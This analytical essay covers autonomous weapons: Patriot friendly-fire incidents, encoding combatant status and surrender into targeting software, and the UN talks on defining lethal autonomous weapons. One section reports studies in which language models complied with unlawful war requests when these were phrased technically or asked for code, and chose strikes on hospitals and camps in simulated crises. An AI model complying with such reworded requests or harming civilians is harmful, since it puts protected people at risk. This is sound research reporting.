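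The F/A-18 case shows how a formally required human decision can have little effect. After the Tornado's loss, commanders left the system in automatic mode but kept the launchers on standby. The system could not fire until someone made a launcher ready, and this step was supposed to allow a second look. When the false track appeared, the officer directing the engagement ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." According to Hawley, the officer only wanted to prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode against ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired.

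This differs from Central Command's statement that the command centre ordered a launch. Hawley's team is probably right, because it had read the inquiry documents and Riggs's sources also describe an order to ready the launchers that set off an automatic sequence. The officer did not know that the launch would need no further human action.

An Army board recommended reprimanding him for not aborting the missile in flight, although Central Command later said no disciplinary action was warranted. Hawley considers the recommendation unfair. The evidence for aborting looked clear afterwards, but the crew had just seen several sources all indicate an incoming missile.

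The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado was free to overrule the machine and had about a minute to decide, but it lacked the information and training to do so. Psychologists call relying too heavily on a machine's output automation bias, and Hawley traces it in this case to decisions made years earlier. A series of operational tests had shown that Patriot misclassified tracks, but the results were not incorporated into operator training. After the 1991 Gulf War, the Army grew more confident in Patriot while shortening training and putting less experienced soldiers in the crews. An Army inquiry criticised training built on "rote drills" and concluded that Patriot was too lethal for crews trained to such a limited standard.

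Better-trained crews would still struggle with the job. In a 2004 message about the shootdowns, Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air defence centre, described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic." People are bad at watching a system that is nearly always right, and the longer it works well, the less reason they have to check it. Hawley concludes that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is in practice fully automated.

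Some crews did overrule the system. According to Riggs, the symbol for White's flight leader also changed to a missile on the screens of a battery about 100 miles further south. Its officers had orders to launch, but they examined the flight data first and held fire. The next day, the battery that had shot down White had 15 missile symbols on its screen at once. It had lost contact with its command centre and was free to shoot, but its officers no longer trusted the system and did not fire. These accounts rest on unnamed sources, but they suggest that human supervision can work when a crew has time to check and reason to doubt. The first battery had more time because it was further away, and the second began to doubt the system only after killing White.

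### The case for automatic fire

Patriot did well against real ballistic missiles. The Defense Science Board counted nine that threatened defended areas. Patriot engaged all nine, eight successfully and one probably successfully, and none caused damage or casualties among coalition forces. The missiles were fairly slow and did not break up in flight as Iraq's Scuds had in 1991, but their short range made them demanding targets.

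A ballistic missile leaves too little time for a person to work through every step of an engagement, and the problem gets worse when many arrive together. If an operator needs 10 seconds to check each track and 12 missiles arrive within a minute, half will go unchecked. Hawley accepts that a crew facing such an attack must give the machine a lot of autonomy, and warns that operators can trust it too little as well as too much.

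Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s built to stop nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Few friendly aircraft fly there, and missing a warhead would have been disastrous. Over Iraq, Patriot faced nine missiles in 30 days among some 41,000 coalition flights. It shot down two friendly aircraft, about one for every 20,500 flights, but these made up 18 per cent of the 11 targets that American units engaged in the war.

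After White's death the Air Force barred Patriot units from engaging anything without its specific approval, even in self-defence. This carried its own risk because, as Hawley points out, a ballistic missile often arrives too quickly for anyone to ask for approval. Iraq fired no more missiles, so the restriction was never tested.

The best arrangement probably depends on the threat. Automatic fire makes sense for ballistic missiles during a heavy attack, but it was hard to justify for a supposed anti-radiation missile in airspace full of returning jets. But a separate setting for each threat would not have saved White, because the system had classified the false track as a ballistic missile.

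### Changes since 2003

The British review led to changes on the aircraft's side. The commander-in-chief of RAF Strike Command recommended an IFF check with a control authority after every take-off and a cockpit warning for any transponder failure. Either could have alerted ZG710's crew that their aircraft was not identifying itself. The Defense Science Board wanted the US military to repair Mode 4, establish safe return corridors for aircraft and give Patriot operators more control over engagements.

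The Army rewrote much of Patriot's software and tried a larger command post, because two people in a van could no longer manage the job. Hawley, whose team took part in a 2006 test of both, reported that simulated friendly fire and the conditions that lead to it were still "all-too-frequent". By 2017 the Army had added incidents like those of 2003 to its training and was teaching operators to question the system's classifications. But it had not lengthened the courses much, and soldiers still left the consoles before they became proficient. Similar mistakes recurred in tests, particularly when events departed from the script.

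The Army had modelled its new command post on the combat information centre of the Navy's Aegis cruisers, where a larger team combines information from many sources. A larger team still depends on the information it receives. In December 2024 one of those cruisers, the USS Gettysburg, shot down an American F/A-18 over the Red Sea and narrowly missed another, according to Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire* (2025). Nobody died. New Lines Magazine's *A Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* reports that the ship had mistaken the aircraft for a Houthi missile. Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) adds that a data link for sharing tracks had been down for about three hours that evening, and that some messages about returning aircraft went unacknowledged.

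## Writing the category of combatant into a machine

Patriot's software classified a jet as a missile, but jets and missiles differ physically, so tighter criteria could have distinguished them. A combatant and a civilian, however, may not differ in any way a sensor can measure. Under Additional Protocol I, whether a person may be attacked depends on which force they belong to, what they are doing and whether they have surrendered.

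### One line of logic, four unknowns

Rare exceptions aside, the rule on which people an attacker may aim at fits on one line. Let *A* mean that a person belongs to the armed forces, *M* that the person is a medic or chaplain, *P* that the person is a civilian taking a direct part in hostilities, and *H* that the person is hors de combat. The person is a lawful target only if

((*A* and not *M*) or *P*) and not *H*

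A programmer could write this in a minute, but it is hard to tell from a camera or radar whether each of the four statements is true.

| Rule | What a sensor can observe | What else the answer depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Armed forces (Article 43) | Uniform, weapon, military vehicle | Membership of a force under responsible command |
| Civilian (Article 50) | No distinctive feature | Not belonging to any of the fighting groups |
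| Doubt (Article 50) | A confidence score | How much doubt is enough to hold fire |
| Direct participation (Article 51(3)) | Shooting, digging, carrying, driving | The purpose of the act, and whether it is over |
| Hors de combat (Article 41) | Raised hands, a dropped weapon, a body lying still | Intention to surrender, ability to fight on |

Article 43 defines a party's armed forces as its organised forces, groups and units under a command that answers to that party. A camera cannot detect a chain of command, so designers need a proxy. Sparrow (2015), in *Twenty Seconds to Comply*, suggested that it might work in some settings to treat every human-sized heat signature within half a metre of a radar echo typical of a firearm as an enemy soldier. This target profile would miss an officer directing artillery from a laptop, but it would match a shepherd with a shotgun, a medic carrying a light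 weapon permitted for self-defence, and a soldier holding a rifle overhead in surrender.

Article 50 gives designers even less guidance, because it defines civilians only by exclusion. Some protected people carry an emblem such as the red cross, but *A Cross-Frequency Protective Emblem* (2023) points out that most do not. An autonomous weapon would have to infer those people's status from signs that they are wounded, unarmed or surrendering.

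Software can apply the rule for doubt by treating anyone below a set confidence score as a civilian, but the Protocol does not specify how much doubt is enough. When Britain ratified it in 1998, it declared that the rule applies only if substantial doubt remains, and that the rule does not override a commander's duty to protect the troops. A programmer has to turn a phrase like "substantial doubt" into a number, which a soldier can act without doing.

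Direct participation depends on the purpose and consequences of an act. The ICRC's 2009 guidance proposed three conditions. The act must be likely to harm a party's military operations, or to kill or injure protected people or destroy protected property. The harm must follow directly from the act, and the act must be designed to help one side against the other. A man digging beside a road at night may be burying a bomb or clearing a drain, and the thermal image could be the same either way. The loss of protection also ends when the participation does, so a label of participant that was correct at nine o'clock may be wrong by half past.

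The rule protecting people who are hors de combat produces similar pairs. Under the usual reading of Article 41, soldiers may attack an enemy who is asleep but not one who is unconscious from a wound, although both are still and warm.

### Arkin's ethical governor

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, worked on the logical part of the problem. In 2009, with funding from the US Army Research Office, he and two colleagues described a program called the ethical governor, named after the device that kept James Watt's steam engine within safe limits. The program sits between the software that proposes an attack and the weapons, and it can block the attack or change how the robot releases the weapon.

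The governor applies a list of constraints. Prohibitions come from the laws of war or the mission's rules of engagement, while obligations come only from the rules of engagement. One prohibition forbids attacks on anything near a cultural landmark, and one obligation requires the robot to attack enemy convoys. Each constraint is a logical statement about facts that other software supplies, such as "the target is near a landmark". The law-of-war constraints stay in place from mission to mission, and changing them requires two-key permission.

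The governor permits an attack only if it passes these checks in order:

1. The robot has authority to use lethal force, someone has taken responsibility for it, and there is a military need.
2. The perception software is certain enough of what the target is. If it is not, the robot can try to get better information.
3. No prohibition applies. If the target has surrendered or is wounded, the robot changes its status to non-combatant and notifies friendly forces to take a prisoner.
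4. At least one obligation applies. Without one, the robot holds fire even though the attack would break no prohibition.
5. Some combination of weapon and release point destroys the target without exceeding the limit on harm to civilians. The program searches for the combination that does the least harm, and the limit rises with the military importance of the target.

Arkin's team tested this in a simulator with an armed drone. In one scenario, enemy soldiers had gathered for a funeral in a cemetery, and the governor blocked the attack because the cemetery counted as a cultural landmark. In the other, an enemy convoy stood between a hospital, a block of flats and a taxi. The program found a release point that spared both buildings but might have killed the people in the taxi, and it allowed the strike because the limit permitted a few civilian deaths.

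These tests show that software can apply such rules consistently once it has the facts, but not that it can find the facts. The team openly assumed that the robot could identify targets accurately in combat and attach a reliable measure of certainty to each. A human rated the target's importance from one to five, and the researchers invented the table that converted this rating into a limit on civilian harm. Surrender was also an input, which somebody or something else had to establish beforehand.

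The cemetery scenario also worked because the rule used a good proxy. A drone with a map can measure distance from a landmark, whereas legality would depend on whether the attack would damage the site and what advantage it would bring. The simpler rule is stricter than the law in this case, and an enemy who learned of it could shelter in cemeteries. Musandu (2014), an independent researcher in Nairobi, similarly expects the governor's finite list of constraints to block many lawful attacks, making the weapon ineffective.

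Arkin told the technology writer Paul Hyman that he did not know whether the Defense Department intended to use the design, because he had received little or no feedback after handing in the project. He told Robohub, a robotics news site, that his group had developed a version for health care.

### Sharkey's objection

Noel Sharkey, a British computer scientist who has campaigned against autonomous weapons, argues that the missing facts cannot be left for later. A computer can carry out any procedure that someone can write down, but nobody has written down an adequate definition of a civilian that a computer could apply. The Protocol defines a civilian by what a civilian is not, and people fill the gaps with common sense. On this view, the governor has no procedure for its second check, however sound the logic of the others.

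Musandu replies that Sharkey overlooks machine learning. A neural network can learn to recognise a cat from enough labelled pictures without being given a definition, and most people could not define a cat precisely anyway. The reply is fair on this point, since object detectors work without definitions in code.

*Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025) notes that machine learning can improve targeting only if potential targets are first turned into objects and sorted into categories. A person has to label the pictures, and although they can see whether a picture shows a cat, they often have to guess whether someone is a combatant from clothes, age, sex or location. The network then learns those guesses.

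More pictures would not solve this. Suppose an army has 100 thermal images of men digging beside roads. Three of the men were burying bombs, but nothing in the images distinguishes them from the rest. Software that uses only the images must treat all 100 men alike, so it either misses the three bombers or flags the 97 others. Other information could help, such as a report that someone had threatened to mine one of the roads. Sharkey's objection is therefore strongest when narrowed to the claim that the legal definition depends on facts that are often absent from the sensor data, and that no software can recover them from that data alone.

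### Language models and the law of targeting

Large language models were trained on a great deal of text about the law of war and can discuss who counts as a civilian, so they might seem to offer the common sense that Sharkey finds missing. Militaries mainly want to use them to plan operations and suggest courses of action, so most tests have examined the models' recommendations.

Mavi, Găitan and Coronado (2025), in *From Rogue to Safe AI*, tested whether eight models would refuse plainly unlawful requests. They wrote 322 prompts asking for violations of the ICRC's 161 rules of customary IHL. Most models rejected the requests, but they were more likely to comply when a prompt used technical language or asked for computer code. A short standing instruction about safety improved the explanations that most models gave for refusing. According to *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025), Claude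 3.7 Sonnet did best at giving explanations, providing them in 80 per cent of cases.

Refusing an openly criminal request is an easy test, because the request itself contains the violation. In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) let models choose their own targets in 90 simulated crises, 30 each with GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1. In every run, six copies of one model played rival nations for 14 turns, each choosing up to three actions per turn from a menu of 30 that ranged from diplomatic messages to air strikes. The menu included five strikes on civilian targets, such as a hospital or a refugee camp, and five on "dual-use" targets, such as a power station.

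| Model | Runs with at least one civilian strike | Civilian strikes per run | Dual-use strikes per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 66.7% | 3.47 | 17.43 |
| GPT-4o | about a third | 1.50 | 16.83 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 16.7% | 0.90 | 14.77 |

A run contained 252 actions if every nation used all of its own, and random choice would have produced 42 civilian strikes. The models clearly avoided these targets, but not reliably. They also became less careful as a crisis went on, with the expected civilian casualties per strike on a civilian or dual-use target rising from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones. Llama struck civilian targets in a larger share of runs than either of the other models and made more such strikes than Gemini, and chance is unlikely to explain these differences. With only 30 runs per model, the other differences in the table could be chance. Drinkall does not claim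 that the results predict how a model adapted for military use would behave, and GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 came out in 2024.

In March 2026, *WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reported a larger test, which gave nine models 136 scenarios based on real conflicts since 1945, with names and places disguised. Where a legal constraint applied, the three commercial models produced plans that complied with the law 85 to 92 per cent of the time, compared with 76 to 82 per cent for three large open models and 31 to 39 per cent for three models small enough for a laptop. The models whose plans broke the law most often also mentioned the relevant legal constraint least often, so the main problem seems to be a failure to notice it.

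These scores warrant caution. The researchers used three of the nine models as judges, and those three came first, second and fourth. The judges applied checklists written by military lawyers, which reduces but does not remove the risk of favouritism. The researchers also report running all their tests in January and February 2026, although OpenAI did not release one of the models, GPT-5.4, until March.

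The results for the small models matter most for weapons, because a drone that has lost its radio link can use only its onboard computer. Li and colleagues compressed these models to make them faster, as engineers commonly do for small devices. After compression, the legal score of one of them, Llama 3.2, fell from 31 to 7.5 per cent. It still took an average of 17 seconds to reach a decision, exceeding the researchers' five-second limit.

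None of these studies tested whether a model can identify a civilian. The prompts described the situation in words, and Drinkall's menu labelled the hospital as a hospital. A language model connected to a camera would still depend on the output of the camera and the recognition software.

### When most people are civilians

A recognition system can classify nearly everyone correctly even when most of the people it flags as combatants are civilians. Suppose a town square holds 1,000 people, of whom 20 are combatants. A classifier that is right 95 per cent of the time for both groups flags 19 of the 20 combatants. It also flags 5 per cent of the 980 civilians, which is 49 people. Of the 68 people flagged, only 28 per cent are combatants.

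Now suppose that dirt on the lens cuts the classifier's accuracy to 70 per cent for combatants and 80 per cent for civilians.

| | Combatants flagged, of 20 | Civilians flagged, of 980 | Combatants as a share of those flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean lens | 19 | 49 | 28% |
| Dirty lens | 14 | 196 | 7% |

The dirt saves five combatants from being flagged and exposes another 147 civilians. The general formula is

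share = *bs* / (*bs* + (1 − *b*)(1 − *c*))

where *b* is the proportion of combatants in the crowd, *s* is the accuracy for combatants and *c* the accuracy for civilians. When *b* is small, nearly everything depends on *c*.

No reasonable reading of the doubt rule would allow an attack on someone who is 72 per cent likely to be a civilian. A classifier that still caught 19 of the 20 combatants could wrongly flag only about one civilian in 5,000 if it were to reach the 99 per cent certainty used as an example at the start, an error rate 250 times lower than one in 20.

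Repeated flags are weaker evidence than they would be if each look were independent. A man with a shovel on his shoulder looks much the same from one frame to the next, and dirt stays on the lens, so whatever fooled the software once will probably fool it again. With independent looks, a second flag from the clean classifier would raise the probability from 28 to 88 per cent, and a third to more than 99 per cent.

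The software may not detect the change. If its designers calibrated it with a clean lens, it could keep reporting a probability of 28 per cent when the true figure is 7 per cent. The ethical governor would have the same weakness, because it compares a certainty with a threshold and cannot check whether that certainty is accurate. As with driverless cars, a partial covering can therefore be more dangerous than a total one, because the software would probably detect a total covering.

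These numbers are invented, but other numbers can produce the same effect. The effect depends as much on where the machine is used as on the machine itself. If 980 of the 1,000 people were combatants, as they might be along a front line, the classifier with a clean lens would flag 931 combatants and one civilian. With a dirty lens it would flag 686 combatants and four civilians, so more than 99 per cent of those flagged would still be combatants.

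### Recognising surrender

Front-line trenches are also where soldiers are most likely to surrender. Sparrow, a philosopher at Monash University in Australia, argues that even if machines become good at telling military objects from civilian ones, recognising surrender would still be harder. The machine has to detect what people are doing as well as what they are, for instance that they have dropped their weapons, left cover and raised their hands. The signals of surrender also vary with the circumstances, so the machine may have to infer what somebody intends by them.

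Perception has become less difficult for machines since 2015, when Sparrow wrote that reliable real-time object recognition was beyond even the best computer vision. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025), which defends autonomous weapons under existing law, argues that machines can now reliably recognise patterns such as raised hands and discarded weapons, and that some existing systems already do.

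It also disputes that recognising surrender requires reading minds. Article 41 protects a person who "clearly expresses an intention to surrender", so the person surrendering has to make that intention clear. Accepted signals include soldiers laying down their arms or raising a white flag, a ship lowering its colours and an aircraft waggling its wings. A soldier who shouts "I surrender" but keeps shooting is not protected.

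That answers the worry about hidden intentions, but not the one about context. A soldier with a shattered arm cannot raise both hands. A man may climb out of a trench with his rifle still slung across his back because he is afraid to reach for it. Most people would understand that he was surrendering, and the law protects anyone who "should be recognized" as hors de combat in the circumstances, whether or not the attacker recognises it.

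The two sides disagree most about what those circumstances include. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* compares an infantryman clearing a trench with a helicopter crew overhead. The infantryman can hear screams and look before firing, so he has a stricter legal duty. The crew has less information and may lawfully attack someone whom the infantryman would have to spare. If the same reasoning covers autonomous weapons, the duty to recognise incapacitated enemies is lighter for a weapon with poor sensors than for one with good sensors, and a commander could lighten it by choosing the cheaper weapon. The article partly closes this gap by accepting that an attacker who cannot recognise incapacitated enemies must attack only those who are clearly still able to fight. But a machine that can identify those people can already do much of what recognising incapacitated enemies requires.

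Even software that is good at detecting surrender would leave some people unprotected. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 soldiers have given up, and that the software correctly classifies 95 per cent of those who have surrendered and 95 per cent of those who have not. It would wrongly spare 45 of the 900 who are still fighting and wrongly approve attacks on five of the 100 who have stopped. An army might accept the first error, but the second would mean that the weapon killed five people whom the law protects as prisoners.

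Sparrow considers four ways around the difficulty: asking a human for permission before each attack, restricting the targets or munitions, giving soldiers electronic beacons with which to surrender, and confining the weapons to particular domains such as the deep sea. He concludes that none is likely to succeed entirely. Beacons, for example, would spare the machine from having to interpret gestures, but only when the soldiers surrendering have one, and a flat battery or a jammed frequency would leave its owner exposed to attack. Troops could also switch one on and keep fighting, so the other side would have reason to distrust the signal.

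*Developing a Trusted Human-AI Network for Humanitarian Benefit* (2021) is more hopeful about technical help. It describes recognising protected symbols, signs of surrender and people who are hors de combat as problems that range from easy to difficult, "but not impossible". Its demonstration covers an easy case, in which a standard detector found the red crosses on the tents and lorries of a mobile military hospital. A red cross is easier to recognise than a wounded soldier because it is meant to be conspicuous and has a roughly standard appearance.

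How much a weapon's inability to recognise surrender matters depends on how long it operates alone. Nobody can surrender to an artillery shell in flight, and the law does not forbid artillery. Sparrow accepts on similar grounds that a weapon on a "tight leash", with little time between launch and impact, could be ethical even if it cannot recognise surrender. A weapon that patrols for hours is different, because people within its reach have time to surrender and it has time to detect that they have. *Targeting people* (Article 36, 2019) adds that the law forbids fighting on the basis that there will be no survivors. A patrolling weapon that cannot recognise surrender comes close to that in practice, whatever its commander intends.

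### Human error and empty battlefields

Supporters of autonomous weapons answer that soldiers make these mistakes too. Arkin argued for the ethical governor on the grounds that robots might eventually behave better than people. A robot does not need to shoot first to save itself, and it does not become angry when a comrade dies. It could also record every shot, whereas *Warfare* (2026), an encyclopedia entry, cites research suggesting that up to 45 per cent of American soldiers and 60 per cent of Marines would not report a comrade who had injured or killed an innocent person.

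It is right to compare autonomous weapons with soldiers, since banning a weapon that made fewer mistakes than soldiers would lead to more deaths. But nobody has measured how the two compare. The survey figures cover silence about crimes, not how often soldiers mistake a civilian for a combatant. Also, whatever fools one copy of a weapon will probably fool the others, as with a fleet of robotaxis, whereas soldiers make different mistakes from one another.

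The other common reply is to use autonomous weapons only where they never have to classify a person as a combatant, so nobody needs to write that category into the machine. Older systems are mostly used this way. *Increasing Complexity* (2023), from the Dutch peace organisation PAX, notes that they have simple target profiles, such as incoming shells and missiles, so an operator can understand what will trigger them. Sparrow makes a similar point about submarine warfare.

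*Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* extends the argument to land wars between regular armies. Much of the fighting there is directed at equipment, and recognising a tank means recognising an object. The article concedes that an anti-tank weapon may attack heavy construction vehicles, but argues that commanders can foresee this and avoid places with too many of them. An attack that hits such a vehicle may still be lawful if the enemy tanks are important enough and no more discriminating weapon is available.

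Confinement solves the problem of numbers better than the problem of surrender. If a tank's crew opens the hatches, raises a white flag and stands beside the tank, a weapon that recognises only the vehicle will still attack it. Confinement also relies on people staying where the commander expects. If families return to a village behind the front while the weapon is in the air, a place where 98 per cent of people were combatants could become one where few are.

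### The ICRC's proposals and the case for existing law

The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (August 2026) proposes writing this confinement into a treaty through two additions to the GGE's draft text. One would ban developing or using autonomous weapons that are triggered by a person's presence, proximity or contact, or whose target profile otherwise represents people. The other would restrict the remaining autonomous weapons to targeting "military objectives by nature", such as tanks, warships, missiles and military radars.

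The ban's wording comes from the CCW's definition of anti-personnel mines. This makes the ban fairly easy to apply, because an inspector can examine a target profile without deciding whether the weapon could ever learn to recognise surrender. The ban would cover a weapon that aimed only at people in enemy uniform, however accurate the weapon was.

The ICRC finds it hard to imagine a realistic combat situation in which using autonomous weapons against people would not create a significant risk of breaking the law, and it mentions wounded and surrendering combatants as well as civilians. It also expects that such weapons would spread to police forces, armed groups and criminals. This second concern does not depend on how well the machines recognise people, so better software would not address it.

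The restriction on objects addresses changes of status. The ICRC's example is a civilian bus that is a military objective by use while it carries soldiers, then goes back to carrying civilians. That change may happen between the weapon's launch and its strike. A warship does not change back in this way. Earlier versions of the group's draft contained this restriction, but it was gone by August, and the ICRC wanted it restored.

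A machine would still need a proxy for "military by nature". An army supply lorry belongs in that category but may look just like a civilian lorry, a confusion that Russia exploits with striped paint. The restriction would work best for objects that don't resemble civilian ones.

The ICRC acknowledges that these proposals go beyond existing IHL. Its opponents question whether that is necessary. According to *Warfare*, Israel, Russia, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States were not among the countries that supported an early ban. Russia and the United States have argued in the CCW talks that existing law already regulates these weapons adequately.

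*Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* makes the scholarly version of their case, arguing that distinction governs how people use weapons and seldom rules out a weapon as such. The law already prohibits attacks that cannot be directed at a military objective and requires attackers to verify targets and avoid excessive harm to civilians. In the earlier example, these rules would forbid sending the classifier into the town square but might well permit using it at the front. A ban on targeting people would prohibit both. If the weapon at the front would have replaced an artillery barrage, the ban could increase the harm to any civilians nearby.

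This is a strong argument against claiming that all autonomous weapons are already illegal. It is a weaker argument against adding new rules, because it depends on commanders being able to predict how often the weapon will be wrong. In the article's words, mistakes will be "fairly predictable" as long as the systems are reliable. Dirt, glare, a moving crowd or an enemy with a printed pattern can change the error rate after launch. A commander who relied on the tested figure of 95 per cent would have acted reasonably on the information available, and the law would judge the decision on that basis, but this would not make civilians any safer.

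The ICRC's rule would prevent that error by banning the lawful uses along with the unlawful ones. The loss to armies would depend on how often they need a weapon to pick out individual soldiers without a human operator, and neither side has published an estimate. States have since extended the talks without adopting a treaty.

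## What makes an autonomous weapon lethal

States discussed "lethal autonomous weapon systems" (LAWS) in the CCW talks for more than ten years before they agreed, on 4 September 2026, on what the phrase covers. The word "lethal" is awkward because it could refer to what a weapon's designers intended, what the weapon has done to people, or what it might do to them.

### The December draft and the September text

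The 18 December draft of the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) describes a lethal autonomous weapon as a combination of weapons and technology that can identify, select and engage a target without a human operator intervening in those tasks. Under the draft's clarification A, a weapon still counts if an operator sets the parameters of its targets. Under B, it still counts if people can use it without killing anyone, for example to damage objects or cause injury. Under C, states may later change the description or exclude certain types of weapon.

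In this draft, "lethal" was part of the name but was not a requirement, so a weapon that could only injure people would have counted. An earlier draft defined "lethal" as the capacity to cause death (Varella, 2025, *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*), but the chair removed that definition in December (Acheson, 2026, *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*).

The September text restored the condition. As Lundgren and Wood quote it, a weapon must be able to identify, select and engage a target without its operator stepping in, and to do so "in a way that results in loss of life".

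Clarification B seems to have survived in some form. The description is now paragraph 25 of the final report, which UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists as document CCW/GGE.1/2026/3. A few hours before states adopted the report, the chair, Ambassador Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, put on record how the group understood the paragraph. According to an automatic UN transcript, the paragraph still had a sub-paragraph B, which he described as "based on the effects of the system", and he said the main sentence and the sub-paragraphs form a single package. His next sentence is garbled in the transcript, but the gist is that a weapon with the required capability counts whenever anyone uses it. Delegates kept negotiating that evening, so his statement is good evidence that B survived, but not proof.

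Even if its wording is unchanged, B now covers fewer weapons. In December it confirmed that a weapon counts whether it kills, injures or only damages objects. Because the main sentence now requires the capability to kill, B can no longer bring in a weapon that lacks it. B can only mean that a weapon able to kill still counts when it kills nobody.

### An interceptor whose debris kills

An interceptor that autonomously finds and rams attack drones over a city targets only machines, but the wreckage sometimes falls on people. Lundgren and Wood use falling debris to argue that the September text is far too broad, because it covers many weapons designed to attack only equipment.

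The chair's statement makes that objection hard to avoid. He said that the words "is capable of" apply to everything after them, including the manner of engagement. The group had considered proposals based on a weapon's design purpose or primary function but had not adopted them. On this reading, the interceptor could count as lethal even though nobody built it to kill.

Nor is there a minimum probability. Suppose each interception has a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing someone on the ground. The chance of at least one death in 1,000 interceptions is then

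1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

A single interception will almost certainly kill nobody, but an air defence unit that carries out many of them will probably kill someone eventually. A narrower reading of the phrase would cover only attacks that usually kill. This would exclude the interceptor, but states would have to decide how often counts as "usually", and the quoted wording provides no basis for deciding.

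Including the interceptor is less absurd than Lundgren and Wood suggest. The December draft includes limits on where a weapon operates and for how long, and anyone who runs air defences over a city should consider where the wreckage will land. The broad description causes more trouble when states want strict rules. A ban on everything in the category would take away their air defences, so governments that own interceptors have a reason to resist either the broad description or the strict rule.

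### Targets that people have chosen as a group

The clarification about target parameters also seems to have changed. The September text refers to a "specific group of targets". The chair explained this as a group selected by the people planning or carrying out the attack, such as a particular formation. His explanation implies that the description excludes a weapon sent against such a group but includes one that is given only a category and itself determines which objects fit that category.

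An operator might order a drone to attack eight tanks she has seen at a crossroads, or to attack any tank in the valley. Only the drone given the second order would count as a lethal autonomous weapon system (LAWS), though both may be the same model with the same software.

This makes some sense, because the operator at the crossroads has checked the targets herself. But the drone still has to find them when it arrives. If the tanks have left or smoke covers the crossroads, the software may lock onto a column of buses further on, and the drone is then choosing a target that nobody picked. The weapon still falls outside the description, because the operator's order decides that before launch, whatever happens to the sensors afterwards.

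### "Non-lethal" rounds that kill

An automatic launcher could guard a fence by firing rubber bullets at anyone who comes near. Its manufacturer would call it non-lethal, and that would be correct by American military usage.

The US Department of Defense's directive *Policy for Non-Lethal Weapons* (1996) defined non-lethal weapons as those explicitly designed and primarily employed to incapacitate people or equipment while minimising deaths, permanent injuries and unwanted damage. It did not require the risk of death or permanent injury to be zero. The directive that replaced it in 2013 kept the emphasis on design and on minimising deaths. "Non-lethal" is therefore a comparison with ordinary weapons. That comparison is reasonable if soldiers would otherwise fire live rounds, but if they would otherwise not fire at all, any deaths from non-lethal rounds are additional.

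*Death, Injury and Disability from Kinetic Impact Projectiles in Crowd-Control Settings* (2017), by Rohini Haar and colleagues, reviews 26 medical studies of rubber bullets, plastic bullets and similar rounds. Of the 1,984 injured people in those studies, 53 died and 300 were left with permanent disabilities. Hits to the head and neck caused about half of the deaths and more than four-fifths of the permanent disabilities. The severity of injuries also depended on the firing distance.

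That is a death rate of 2.7 per cent among the injured people in the studies. The death rate per round fired is lower, because many rounds miss and people with bruises seldom end up in a medical study. If only one round in 50 caused an injury serious enough to appear in a study, the rate would be about one death per 1,900 rounds. One in 50 is a guess, and nobody knows the real figure because police forces rarely publish how many rounds they fire.

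This uncertainty hardly matters under the September text. The rounds can kill, so the launcher is capable of engaging people in a way that results in loss of life. The same machine can therefore be non-lethal under the American definition, which is based on design and normal use, and a lethal autonomous weapon under the GGE's, which is based on capability.

The launcher's sensors also affect how deadly it is. Suppose its designers program it not to fire at anyone closer than 15 metres, and it estimates distance from a person's height in the camera image, as the drones in the umbrella tests did. A child 1.1 metres tall at 10 metres looks as tall as a 1.7-metre adult at about 15.5 metres, so the launcher would fire at the child. Tests on adults would not reveal the problem, and the ammunition would still be labelled non-lethal.

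Deaths are also a poor measure of the harm such rounds do. In *Ocular Trauma by Kinetic Impact Projectiles during Civil Unrest in Chile* (2021), Álvaro Rodríguez and colleagues counted 182 patients with eye injuries from such projectiles in about six weeks of protests in 2019. A launcher whose rounds could blind people but never kill them would have counted as a LAWS in December but would not now.

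### An armed drone with painted cameras

Suppose someone paints over the cameras of a drone that normally finds and attacks soldiers by itself, so that it can no longer identify anyone. On a strict reading, a definition limited to weapons "capable of" identifying targets stops covering the drone. But it is still armed, and its fallback behaviour may be to fly to the last place it detected soldiers and attack there.

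Lundgren and Wood raise this problem against the American definition, under which an autonomous weapon is one that "can select and engage targets" after activation. They argue that, read strictly, a rule worded this way covers only working machines, not ones that are malfunctioning or temporarily limited. They admit that this may look like a quibble. A court would probably treat the drone like a lorry with a flat battery, which is still a motor vehicle. But diplomats have argued over single words in this description for years, so it is worth the small effort of closing the gap.

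One proposed definition describes an autonomous weapon system as a machine-based weapon system that, "if properly functioning", can identify, select and engage targets without human input at the time. The quoted condition keeps a drone in this category even when its lenses are painted over, because it could do all this with clean lenses.

The phrase "properly functioning" is ambiguous when a drone's camera has been painted over. The camera correctly registers that no light is arriving, and the software correctly detects nobody in the black image. One could say that the drone is functioning properly but can't identify a target, which would exclude it from the definition. Lundgren and Wood clearly want to include weapons with temporary limitations, so "if properly functioning and in the conditions it was designed for" would express their intention better.

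Their remedy also ties the label to design, as they intend. The label therefore gives no information about how the weapon behaves when something goes wrong, which may be where much of the danger lies. Suppose, with invented figures, that the drone's cameras work on 99 flights out of 100, and that it then attacks the wrong people once in 1,000 flights. On the remaining flights it is blinded, attacks the last recorded position and hits the wrong people one time in five. Over 100,000 flights, it makes 99 wrong attacks with working cameras and 200 without them, so about two-thirds of the wrong attacks come from 1 per cent of the flights. An otherwise identical drone that lands when blinded would make only the 99, but it would have the same label.

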